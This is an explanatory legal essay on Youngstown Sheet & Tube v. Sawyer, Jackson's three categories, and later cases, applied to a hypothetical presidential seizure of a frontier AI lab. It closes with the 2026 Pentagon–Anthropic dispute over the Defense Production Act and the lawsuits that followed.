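# Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer (1952) and proposals to nationalize frontier AI labs

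## Truman's seizure of the steel mills and the Supreme Court's decision

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Harry Truman had no power to take over most of the country's steel mills on his own authority, even though American troops were fighting in Korea and a strike was hours away when he acted. The case is one of the main American authorities on what a president may do without Congress. It bears on artificial intelligence because, since 2024, writers on AI policy have argued over whether the US government should take control of the frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A president who tried to do this by order would probably argue, much as Truman did, that the country's defense depends on a private industry, that the danger is close, and that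 Congress is slow. In a seizure, the government takes possession or control of private property, whether or not it also takes legal ownership. In a nationalization, it takes both ownership and control of a private company or industry. Truman seized the mills but did not nationalize them, because their shareholders owned them throughout.

### The wage dispute and the order of April 8

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and Truman sent troops without a declaration of war from Congress. Later that year Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense and at the time also let him control wages and prices. A pay dispute in the steel industry therefore involved the union, the companies, and the officials who controlled steel prices.

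The steelworkers' contract ran until December 31, 1951. In November their union asked for 35 cents more an hour, according to lawyer Joshua Korman's primer on the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The talks made no progress, and on December 18 the union gave notice that it would strike when the contract expired. On December 22 Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could investigate and recommend terms but not impose them, and the union agreed to keep working in the meantime. On March 20, 1952, the Board recommended a package that Korman values at 26 cents an hour. The union was willing to settle on those terms, but the companies refused unless the government let them raise the price of steel by $12 a ton.

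In *Radio and Television Address to the American People*, Truman (1952) said the steel companies were earning about $19.50 a ton and that the price law already entitled them to nearly $3 more. He calculated that the Board's terms would cost them $4 or $5 a ton, leaving a profit of $17 or $18, compared with a little over $11 in the three years before the war. He feared that if he gave way on steel, he could not hold prices down in any other industry. Truman's figures came from one side of a bitter dispute, but they explain why he blamed the companies for the deadlock and did not settle it by granting a price rise.

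On April 4 the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. Truman signed Executive Order 10340 on April 8 and gave his broadcast at 10:30 that night. The order directed Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take possession of and run as many of the listed companies' plants as he thought necessary. Truman relied on the Constitution and laws in general and on his position as commander in chief, without citing a particular statute. In court his lawyers called this "inherent power", meaning power that a president claims directly from the Constitution without a statute.

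Very little changed at the mills. Sawyer took over 88 of them by telegram, as Korman recounts, and told the company presidents to stay on as "operating managers" for the United States. They were to keep a separate set of books and fly the American flag. Under the order, the companies could keep collecting revenue and paying dividends. Sawyer's authority to set the terms of employment was the one power that mattered, because Truman hoped the threat of a government-imposed raise would push the companies into a quick settlement. The order had no end date, and Sawyer was to return the mills when he judged that defense no longer required holding them.

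The union called off its strike. The next morning Truman reported the seizure to Congress, and on April 21 he wrote again that Congress could reject it if it wished. Congress neither approved the seizure nor ended it.

### The statutes Truman passed over

Truman had other legal tools, and his decision not to use them did a great deal to lose him the case.

The obvious alternative to seizure was the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which Congress had passed over Truman's veto. If a strike threatened national health or safety, the president could appoint a board of inquiry. After the board reported, the government could ask a court for an injunction that held off the strike for up to 80 days. If the dispute outlasted the injunction, the president had to report to Congress with recommendations. Truman told his radio audience that a board would need a week or two, during which the mills would stand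 idle, and that the union had already voluntarily postponed its strike for 99 days. In a speech to Congress on June 10 (Truman Library, 1952), he added that an injunction would hold the workers to their old wages and leave the companies with no reason to bargain. His objection about delay is the weakest of these, because the Act also covered threatened strikes and he could have appointed a board while the talks were still failing.

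The Selective Service Act of 1948 let the president order goods that the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission needed, and take immediate possession of a plant if the producer refused or failed to deliver by his deadline. Truman's lawyers had doubts about using this clause, which did not mention strikes. The government also mostly bought finished weapons rather than steel from the mills, so it would first have had to place orders and wait for the companies to default on them. Justice Tom Clark later pointed out that the wording was broader than the lawyers feared, because the comparable laws of 1916 and 1940 applied only to a producer who "refused", and Congress had since added "fails".

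The third route was section 201 of the Defense Production Act, which allowed the president to requisition equipment and supplies for defense, meaning to take them compulsorily and pay for them. For land and buildings, the government had to use condemnation, the ordinary legal process for compulsory purchase. In the Supreme Court, the government's lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. This argument was awkward because it conceded that Congress had provided a way to take property for defense and that the president had found it inconvenient.

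Congress had also considered allowing almost exactly what Truman did, and had refused. The government's wartime power to seize struck plants lapsed at the end of 1946, after a run of coal and telephone strikes. While Congress was writing the Taft-Hartley Act the next year, a member of the House proposed an amendment letting the president seize any industry where a stoppage endangered public health or security. The House rejected it by more than three to one. In the Senate, Robert Taft said he was unwilling to pass such a law before an emergency arose. He argued that the Act's 80-day injunction would give Congress plenty of time to pass one for the particular case.

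### Fifty-five days in the courts

Lawyers for two steel companies reached a federal judge's house 27 minutes after Truman finished speaking. A second judge, Alexander Holtzoff, refused on April 9 to halt the seizure, and the case passed to a third, David Pine. At Pine's hearing, Holmes Baldridge of the Justice Department argued that courts had no power to restrain the president and that only elections and impeachment limited what he could do in an emergency. Korman reports that this argument shocked nearly everyone in Truman's administration. On April 29 Pine ruled against the government and issued an injunction, and the steelworkers walked out. The Court of Appeals suspended the injunction by five votes to four, and the strikers returned to work at Truman's request.

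On May 3, union and company leaders had reached an agreement in principle at the White House when they learned that the Supreme Court would hear the case and that the government could not raise wages until the Court ruled. With the threat of an imposed raise gone, the companies withdrew their concessions.

Truman expected to win. He or Franklin Roosevelt had appointed all nine justices. Much of the government's case relied on a memorandum that one of them, Tom Clark, had written as attorney general. Chief Justice Fred Vinson had also privately told Truman before the seizure that the Court would probably uphold it. The justices heard argument on May 12 and 13 and ruled on June 2, fifty-five days after Truman's order.

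### Black's opinion for the Court

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Supreme Court, first considered whether to decide the constitutional question before a full trial. Pine had granted only a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order, and the government argued that the companies should wait and sue for money later. Black replied that earlier cases made it doubtful whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful taking, and that the harm to a business run by the government would be hard to measure. The Court therefore decided the question without waiting for a trial.

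Black's argument depends on the premise that a president's power to issue such an order must come either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He found no act of Congress that authorized the seizure. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either statute that allowed seizures, and Congress had declined in 1947 to adopt seizure as a way of settling labor disputes.

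The only remaining source of authority was the Constitution. The government argued that three provisions together implied the president's power, though it did not claim that any of them granted it expressly: the grant of "executive Power", the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and the command of the armed forces. Black first rejected the military argument. He wrote that the precedents for broad military power concerned commanders in a theater of war, and that keeping labor disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". He found no support in the other two provisions either, because a duty to execute the laws implies that someone else makes them. A president's part in lawmaking is limited to recommending and vetoing bills. Truman's order, however, had the form of a statute: it gave reasons for a policy, set out the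 policy as a rule, and authorized an official to write further rules under it. Black acknowledged that earlier presidents might have seized businesses without Congress's permission, but he held that Congress had not lost its own power as a result.

Black had no doubt that Congress itself could authorize the taking of the mills. His objection was to who had given the order.

### Three other routes to the same result

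Each of the five justices who voted with Black wrote a concurrence, an opinion that agrees with the result but gives separate reasons. Robert Jackson's, which ranks a president's power by what Congress has said on the subject, is probably the one later courts have quoted most. The differences among the justices' reasons matter for any future seizure.

Felix Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but thought the separation of powers was more complicated than Black suggested. He argued that long practice can show what the vague words "executive Power" mean, provided that presidents have followed the practice steadily, that Congress has known of it, and that nobody has questioned it. His example was *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), in which the Court let President Taft withdraw public land from private claims because presidents had done so 252 times over 80 years. Frankfurter found no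 comparable practice of seizing industry. He counted eleven seizures by Woodrow Wilson, all at least nominally under statutes. Roosevelt had carried out twelve before Congress gave him a general seizure power in June 1943; existing law covered three of those, and six more came after Congress had declared war. Frankfurter thought the remaining three, all between June and December 1941, were too few and too close together to establish a practice. He also counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had granted seizure powers, always with limits. He treated Congress's refusal to grant such a power in 1947 as equivalent to a prohibition in the Taft-Hartley Act.

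William Douglas argued that only Congress can authorize a seizure, or make one lawful afterwards by ratifying it, because only Congress can raise the revenue to pay for it. Even a week-long seizure is a taking of property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally the property's market value. On this reasoning the size of the emergency is irrelevant, since a crisis does not give the president a power to tax and spend. Douglas also warned that a "kindly President" might use the power to raise wages and the next might use it to break unions.

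Clark, whose vote Truman never forgave, agreed only with the result. He believed that the Constitution gives a president extensive authority in a grave national emergency, whether or not it is called "inherent." But he took *Little v. Barreme* (1804) to mean that the president must follow any procedures Congress has laid down for a type of crisis. In that case, Congress had authorized the navy to seize certain ships sailing to French ports, and the Court held that the president could not lawfully extend this to ships coming from them. Where Congress has laid down no procedures, Clark thought, the president's power depends on how serious the crisis is. Congress had supplied three sets of procedures that applied to the steel dispute, and Truman had tried only one, mediation under the Defense Production Act, which did not authorize him to seize the mills.

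### Vinson's dissent

Vinson wrote the longest opinion, a dissent joined by Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. He began with Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett's uncontested sworn statement that 84 percent of the output of certain alloy steels was going into military goods and that a stoppage would cut weapons production at once. Vinson argued that Truman was executing laws, not making them. Congress had ordered a vast arms program, which a shutdown would wreck, and price controls, which the companies' price demand would wreck. Temporary possession of the mills preserved both until Congress could decide, and Truman had told Congress the morning after the seizure that the decision belonged to it. Vinson added that no statute forbade seizure and that the Taft-Hartley procedure was optional.

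Much of the dissent is a history of presidents acting without waiting for Congress, from George Washington calling out the militia in Pennsylvania onward. The items closest to steel are these:

- Abraham Lincoln took the rail and telegraph lines leading to Washington during the Civil War.
- Wilson took industrial plants and the railroads during the First World War.
- Roosevelt took an aircraft factory at Inglewood, California, in June 1941, then a shipbuilder and an aircraft-parts plant before Pearl Harbor. Five more companies and the nation's coal mines followed during the war.
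- In 1944 Roosevelt took properties of the retailer Montgomery Ward, which had defied a wartime labor board.

Vinson added that when Congress did pass a seizure law in 1943, its sponsors said they were backing a power the president already had. He also quoted pages of the government's brief in *Midwest Oil* in favor of strong presidents. John W. Davis, who argued the case for the steel companies, had signed that brief as solicitor general.

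Vinson's list of precedents is long but weak. Many entries, such as the Louisiana Purchase and the occupation of Iceland, have nothing to do with taking over a business, and Frankfurter had already ruled out most of the seizures because a statute or a declared war supported them. The real precedents are the three seizures from 1941. Vinson's stronger argument concerns what a president should do in the days before Congress can vote, a question nobody in the majority answered well.

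### What the six votes had in common

The justices disagreed more than the vote suggests about whether a president can ever seize a private business in an emergency, away from a battlefield, without a statute authorizing it. Black and Douglas said no. Four justices accepted some such power. They were the three dissenters and Clark, who required that Congress had prescribed nothing and that the danger was grave enough. The other three left the question at least partly open. Frankfurter did not decide the case in which Congress had passed no relevant law, or that of a brief seizure that would lapse automatically unless Congress approved it. Harold Burton did not decide what a president could do when an invasion or attack was imminent. Jackson intensely disliked emergency powers but allowed that a president might sometimes act when Congress had been silent.

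Black's opinion is the opinion of the Court because Frankfurter, Douglas, Jackson and Burton formally joined it, making a majority of five. But Frankfurter, Burton, Jackson and Clark all put great weight on what Congress had already done about seizures and strikes. Without the existing statutes and Congress's refusal in 1947 to authorize seizures in labor disputes, the steel companies might not have had five votes.

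### The strike and the shortage

Truman ordered the mills returned at once, and the steelworkers struck the same day. On June 10 he asked Congress in person for a law authorizing a temporary seizure. The Senate rejected a proposal along these lines 47 to 32, according to the Truman Library, and then voted 49 to 30 to ask him to use the Taft-Hartley Act, which he declined to do. Meanwhile, his officials began ordering steel directly from the mills so that the seizure clause of the Selective Service Act would apply if he needed it, and this cumbersome procedure was evidently workable with a few weeks' preparation.

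The strike lasted a little over seven weeks, until July 24. Korman gives the terms as 21 cents an hour for the workers and $5.20 a ton for the companies, very close to the deal that had fallen through on May 3. He reports that 21 million tons of steel and $400 million in wages were lost, with 600,000 steelworkers and more than 1.4 million people in other industries out of work.

It is harder to say whether Truman was right about the danger. He had told the country that there was no stockpile of the steel that defense needed and that a stoppage would halt the shells going to Korea. TIME's *STEEL*, a news report from the period of the seizure, described a glut in which some kinds of steel were hard to sell and a Cleveland truck maker was getting sheet at 10 percent below the official ceiling price. That does not quite refute Truman, because he was talking about the grades used in weapons, not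 truck sheet. The strike itself is better evidence. Both sides promised to keep the most urgent military steel moving, but by mid-June plants making tanks and rockets had closed or cut their shifts, and on July 22 the Army shut its largest shell factory. Korman, following the biographer David McCullough, reports that arms production fell by a third. He also cites General James Van Fleet, who said on returning from Korea in 1953 that his troops had been short of ammunition in the summer and early fall of 1952. That report comes by way of Truman's memoirs, and Truman had an interest in preserving it. The damage seems to have been real, but it built up over weeks, and the Senate voted on a seizure law little more than a week into the strike.

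## Jackson's three categories and a seizure ordered by a president alone

Robert Jackson joined Black's opinion but did not think judges could settle questions of presidential power by reading constitutional clauses one at a time. He had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, and he admitted that advising a president had probably shaped his views more than legal doctrine had. After a century and a half of argument about the presidency, he wrote, both sides had quotations that "largely cancel each other". He therefore started from what Congress had done about the disputed matter.

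### The test and the steel mills

In his concurrence in the Supreme Court's steel decision, Jackson sorted presidential acts into three categories, a grouping he called "somewhat over-simplified":

1. **Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication.** The president's authority is "at its maximum", because he has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate. Jackson's example was a seizure under a statute. Courts would presume it valid, and anyone challenging it would carry a heavy burden.
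2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president has only what the Constitution gives him directly. Jackson described a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share authority, or where it is unclear which of them holds it. If Congress does nothing, its inaction may in practice invite the president to act. Jackson expected the result to depend on "the imperatives of events" more than on legal theory.
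3. **The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress.** His power is "at its lowest ebb", because he has only his own constitutional powers minus any that Congress has over the matter. A court can uphold him only by holding that Congress may not legislate on the subject at all.

The government had conceded that no statute authorized Truman's order, which ruled out category one. Jackson ruled out category two because Congress had already covered the seizure of private property with three statutes, which Truman had not used, and so had not left it "an open field". That left category three, where Truman could win only if seizing struck plants was beyond Congress's control.

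The government's lawyers argued that Truman had sent troops to Korea on his own authority and that this gave him the power to seize what the troops needed. Jackson found this alarming, because a president could then enlarge his power at home by starting a conflict abroad. The Constitution makes Congress responsible for raising and supporting armies. Even in wartime, the Third Amendment lets the army house soldiers in private homes only as the law prescribes. Jackson would give a president the widest latitude in using force against the outside world, but not in turning it "inward" on a lawful dispute between companies and workers.

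The government's chief precedent was Roosevelt's seizure of the North American Aviation plant in June 1941, which Jackson had defended as attorney general. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026), an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's law review, reports that he rebuked the government's lawyers at oral argument for relying on his old statements. In his concurrence he listed the differences between the 1941 seizure and Truman's. North American was under contract to supply the government and had government-owned machinery and materials in its plant. A 1940 statute allowed the seizure of plants that refused defense orders. The owners had all but consented, and the strike violated the union's agreement. Jackson added that he would not in any case let "earlier partisan advocacy" bind him as a judge. Some of these distinctions concern the merits of the strike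 more than the president's authority, and Jackson conceded that the company might have objected to the 1941 seizure on technical grounds. The statute matters most because it moves the seizure toward category one.

Truman's lawyers also asked the Court to recognize an emergency power based on necessity alone. Jackson answered that the framers had known emergencies well. Martial law aside, the only special power they expressly provided was to suspend habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a court review the detention) during rebellion or invasion. He suspected they had foreseen that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", since a crisis gives a ruler a pretext for taking power. Germany's Weimar constitution let its president suspend basic rights when public order was in danger. Governments used that clause more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler had the rights suspended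 for good. Britain gave its ministers near-dictatorial powers in both world wars, but Parliament granted those powers and could dismiss the ministers. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are safe only when someone other than the executive controls them. Congress could easily supply them, and by 1939 it had passed 99 grants of emergency or wartime power. But he warned that no court could keep power in Congress's hands if Congress was not "wise and timely" in meeting its problems.

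### From three categories to a spectrum

The Court loosened Jackson's test in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which arose from the agreement that freed the American hostages in Iran. To carry out the agreement, the government transferred frozen Iranian assets and suspended claims against Iran in American courts. A company with such a claim sued. The Court upheld the government's actions by a vote of 8–1, according to the legal website Constitutional Law Reporter. William Rehnquist, a former law clerk of Jackson's, wrote the opinion. He found clear authority for the transfer in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on economic measures against foreign threats. He found no statute that specifically authorized suspending the claims, but he upheld the suspension because of related statutes and a long practice of presidents settling such claims without objection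 from Congress.

In Dames & Moore v. Regan (text on Open Casebook), Rehnquist wrote that a president's act falls "at some point along a spectrum" between explicit authorization and explicit prohibition by Congress. He thought this particularly true of responses to international crises, which Congress can hardly foresee in detail. He added that Congress's failure to delegate a power does not imply disapproval, especially in foreign policy and national security. A lawyer defending the seizure of an AI lab would quote both passages. Jackson had also said that Congress's silence may invite a president to act, but Rehnquist was readier to treat it as consent.

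In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents are absolutely immune from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers and at least presumptively immune for other official acts. Chief Justice John Roberts described the exclusive powers, such as the pardon, with Jackson's phrase "conclusive and preclusive". Jackson used that phrase in his concurrence when warning that courts must scrutinize any claim to such a power "with caution". *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* argues that Roberts inverted Jackson's reasoning, and a comparison of the two passages supports this.

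The immunity decision may protect a former president from prison, but it does not protect his order from an injunction, so a seized company could still ask a court to block the seizure. Roberts repeated Black's rule that a president's authority must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he cited Truman's order as one that exceeded that authority. The essay reports a warning from the law professor Trevor Morrison that the Trump administration was "inching in the direction of" a much broader reading, under which courts could not review presidential orders about carrying out the law. Truman's lawyers defended the seizure as a way of executing the laws, so that reading would in effect overrule Youngstown, which Roberts showed no sign of wanting to do.

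### *Learning Resources* and national security

The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) is the closest recent guide to how the justices would treat a president who claims sweeping economic power in an emergency. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used IEEPA to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" imports in a declared emergency but does not mention tariffs. On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the statute does not authorize them.

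The government had conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the question was whether the statute granted one. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear authorization from Congress before they read a statute to grant powers of vast importance. The government asked for an exception for emergency statutes, but Roberts refused, quoting Jackson's line about kindling emergencies. He added that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in effect, including the first, declared over four decades earlier during the Iranian hostage crisis. He also refused an exception for foreign affairs, because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone. He left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign affairs.

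The other three justices in the majority, Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to decide the case. Brett Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, read IEEPA as clearly authorizing the tariffs. He also argued that the major questions doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs or national security.

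Del Terzo (2026) explains in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* that Gorsuch and Barrett disagreed about where the doctrine comes from. Gorsuch applies it with full force when a president is using power that belongs to Congress, and relaxes it where the president has constitutional authority of his own. Barrett sees it as part of reading a statute in context, so history and practice can help make an authorization clear. No majority has therefore decided how far a national security purpose reduces the need for clear statutory language. That question would matter a great deal if a president used an old defense statute to take over a lab.

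### An order to take a lab's data centers and model weights

Suppose a president orders the Secretary of Commerce to seize a frontier AI lab's data centers and model weights, and the lab sues. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The president says a foreign rival is about to overtake the United States, and cites the Constitution and the president's position as commander in chief but no statute.

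The order starts outside category one, as Truman's did. The government's lawyers could still look for a statute afterwards. Roberts noted that the government invoked IEEPA's predecessor for President Nixon's 1971 import surcharge only after the fact, as a defense in court. IEEPA itself would be a poor choice here. The lawyers might argue that it reaches a lab with foreign investors, because it covers property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. But the powers it lists include to "regulate" and to "direct and compel", not to take over and run a business. The Court did not read "regulate" to authorize tariffs, so it is unlikely to read it to authorize seizing a company. If Congress passed a statute that plainly allowed the seizure, the lab would lose most of its argument about presidential power.

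The president's lawyers would place the seizure of an AI lab in category two, arguing that Congress has never addressed it. Congress's 1947 refusal to authorize seizures concerned strikes, and the Taft-Hartley Act gives a president no procedure for handling a dangerous model or one that a rival is trying to steal. Under *Dames & Moore*, congressional silence on a matter of national security is not disapproval. AI also changes faster than Congress legislates, which is the kind of pressure Jackson thought would decide cases in this "zone of twilight." Clark's concurrence supports the president's case because it ties a president's power to the gravity of the crisis when Congress has prescribed no procedure.

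This argument is respectable, but it depends on defining the subject narrowly. Jackson asked whether Congress had left the seizure of private property open, and Congress has legislated on that subject repeatedly. *Dames & Moore* is also an awkward precedent for taking over an American company because it concerned claims against a foreign government. Presidents had long settled such claims, but no president has made a practice of taking over technology companies. The official summary of *Learning Resources* calls *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow".

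Even if a court agreed that Congress had been silent, which would put the seizure in Jackson's zone of twilight, the president would still need a power of his own to order it. Jackson concluded that neither the command of the armed forces nor the duty to execute the laws gave the president a power to seize industry. Black's opinion, which lower courts must follow, is stricter than Jackson's.

To place the seizure in category three, the lab's lawyers would start with the Defense Production Act. Congress gave presidents the power to requisition property under the act in 1950, let that power lapse in 1953, and has since renewed the act many times without it. The latest extension runs through September 2026, according to an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. The lab would argue that Congress knew how to grant this power and chose to withhold it, while keeping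 milder powers over private industry. The Selective Service Act's clause on unfilled defense orders, one of the policies Jackson relied on, is also still law.

The lapse is weaker evidence of disapproval than the House's vote against seizures in 1947. Congress let a wartime clause expire in 1953 as the fighting in Korea was ending, perhaps only because it no longer seemed necessary. Nobody was thinking about software, and Rehnquist's warning against reading disapproval into a failure to delegate applies directly. But the lapse and the surviving statutes show that Congress has long set the terms on which a president may take property for defense, so the order belongs nearer to prohibition than to silence on Rehnquist's spectrum. The president would probably lose in peacetime under either category, and the choice between them would mainly affect how much room a sympathetic judge had to rule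 for him.

The facts of the North American Aviation seizure suggest that a president might have a better chance in court if the lab were under contract to deliver a military system, kept government equipment in its data centers, or agreed to the takeover because it could no longer protect its weights from theft. A lab that agreed would have little reason to sue.

In 1952 the government could return the steel mills on the day it lost. If officials copied a lab's model weights before a judge acted, the lab could get its servers back but would still have lost exclusive control of the model. To prevent this, its lawyers would need an injunction within hours, whereas Judge Pine's came three weeks after the mills were seized.

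### War and attack

A declared war would help the president less than it might seem. Jackson assumed for the sake of argument that the country was at war in fact, and he still denied that the commander in chief could seize the industries that supplied the army. A declaration would help mainly because it would be an act of Congress and could bring into force statutes that apply only in wartime. The president would do better to cite one of those statutes than to rely on the war itself.

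A seizure during an attack on the United States is a harder case. Burton expressly set that case aside, and Clark's test, based on the gravity of the emergency, would favor the president unless Congress had prescribed a procedure. Clark also cited *United States v. Russell* (1871), part of an older line of cases on military necessity, for the army's power to take property in an area of combat. William Douglas distinguished seizures connected with military operations from Truman's.

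If a foreign power were using a lab's servers to attack the electric grid, soldiers who entered the building and cut its power would have a good claim to be defending the country. That claim would not obviously cover holding the company for months and running its models for the government, because Congress would have had time to vote by then.

### Lawyers who cite the steel case about AI companies

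The lawyers who have applied these cases to AI have mostly considered orders less drastic than a seizure. In *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, Andrew Lee, Jason Loring and Graham Ryan (2026) of the American law firm Jones Walker discuss the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove safety restrictions from its AI model, Claude. They argue that developers build such restrictions into a model through training, so removing them produces a different and less predictable system. They therefore distinguish an order to sell an AI system from an order to sell it "without the controls you built into it". They write that the second order raises questions under the *Youngstown* framework and possibly under the First Amendment.

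Lee and colleagues do not say which of Jackson's categories applies or how a court should rule, and they do not discuss the government taking possession of the company. Their distinction is sound, but a court would first ask whether the Defense Production Act covers forced redesign, because an official who invokes the act is claiming category one. The steel case would become relevant only if the act does not cover it, since the government would then have to rely on inherent power, as Truman did. Anthropic invoked *Youngstown* in a lawsuit it filed on the day the article appeared.

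Del Terzo starts from the tariff decision and writes about controls on exports and foreign investment, which also leave companies in private hands. Following Gorsuch's approach, he asks what authority a president would have without the statute. He finds very little for civilian AI technology, because a president has no inherent power to stop a private company from selling its products abroad. For chips with clear military uses and foreign purchases of sensitive companies, he sees a plausible basis in the president's responsibility for defense. A frontier model can draft contracts for one customer and plan military operations for another, so each side in a seizure case could use part of his argument.

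## What the Defense Production Act lets a president demand of an AI company

A president who cites the Defense Production Act (DPA) starts from a much better legal position than Truman had. An order that Congress has authorized belongs in the first and strongest of Jackson's three categories, so a company gains little by arguing that presidents may not make law. It has to show that the act does not cover what the government wants. Most of the argument is therefore about how to read a few broad phrases in the act, which was designed for factories.

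### What remains of the 1950 act

Congress renewed three of the original act's seven titles in 1953 and let the other four lapse, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Those four covered requisitioning property, controlling prices and wages, settling labor disputes, and regulating consumer and real estate loans. Section 201, which Truman's lawyers had called too cumbersome, was in the requisition title. Today's act lets the government direct what a company produces and who gets it first, but it does not transfer ownership of the company or its equipment.

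Title I contains the powers that matter most to an AI lab:

- **Rated orders.** The president can require that a defense order "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order".
- **Compelled contracts.** He can "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by anyone he finds capable of carrying it out.
- **Allocation.** He can "allocate materials, services, and facilities", on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he thinks national defense requires.

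Title III lets the president make loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII lets the president gather information from industry, and President Biden used this power on AI developers in Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 of the order required them to report on their training runs, their model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump later rescinded the order, which Republicans had called overreach.

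Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that this precedent makes it harder for a lab to claim that the act does not cover AI at all. He thinks it also helps labs, because a duty to report is far milder than a duty to produce. Congress has also widened the act's definition of "national defense" since the Cold War to include emergency preparedness, critical infrastructure and homeland security, so a lab would struggle to show that its work falls outside that definition.

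### Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, threatened to use Title I against Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these events in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

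That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

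Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Or he might invoke the DPA to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. As Rozenshtein pointed out the next day and Lin did later, these threats were hard to reconcile, because a DPA order assumes the country needs the company's product, while the designation treats the product as a danger.

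Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He also declared in his post that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. This came close to a compelled contract, but he cited no statute for it.

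The government never issued the DPA order it had threatened. It may have found a ban easier to defend, because it is normally free to choose its suppliers, whereas no one had used the DPA to settle a dispute like this one. A ban could also show other labs what would happen if they refused, though it could not give the Pentagon an unrestricted Claude.

### The lawsuits and the steel case

The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on March 9. Lin, in California, blocked the bans on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the terms of a 2010 law on sabotage by adversaries. The official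 whose memorandum called Anthropic a hostile company had emailed Amodei two days later that they were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic lost the one claim that relied on *Youngstown*. It argued that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized Trump's order to every agency. Lin accepted the rule from Black's opinion that a presidential order needs authority from one or the other, and that a court may stop agencies from carrying out an order that has neither. But she held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded whatever background constitutional authority he had. It had mentioned four contracting statutes and Congress's power over spending only in passing. She also quoted *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that an allegation that a president exceeded a statute does not by itself raise a constitutional claim.

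That point would matter even more in a fight over the DPA. A lab arguing that the act gives a president less power than he or she claims would be making a statutory claim, so the steel case would help it less than the case's fame suggests. Lin did cite the case a second time, in Anthropic's favor. When the government objected that she could not issue a declaration against the president, she answered that she was restraining only the agencies, as the Court had restrained Sawyer in 1952.

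The other challenge went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which is the only court that reviews designations under a broader 2018 law on supply chain security. The court refused on April 8 to suspend the designation, and on September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the law covers any manipulation of a product that could deny the government its use, whatever the motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic said it could not switch off a deployed model. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement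 would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The California ruling still protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September decision was still the latest ruling on that date.

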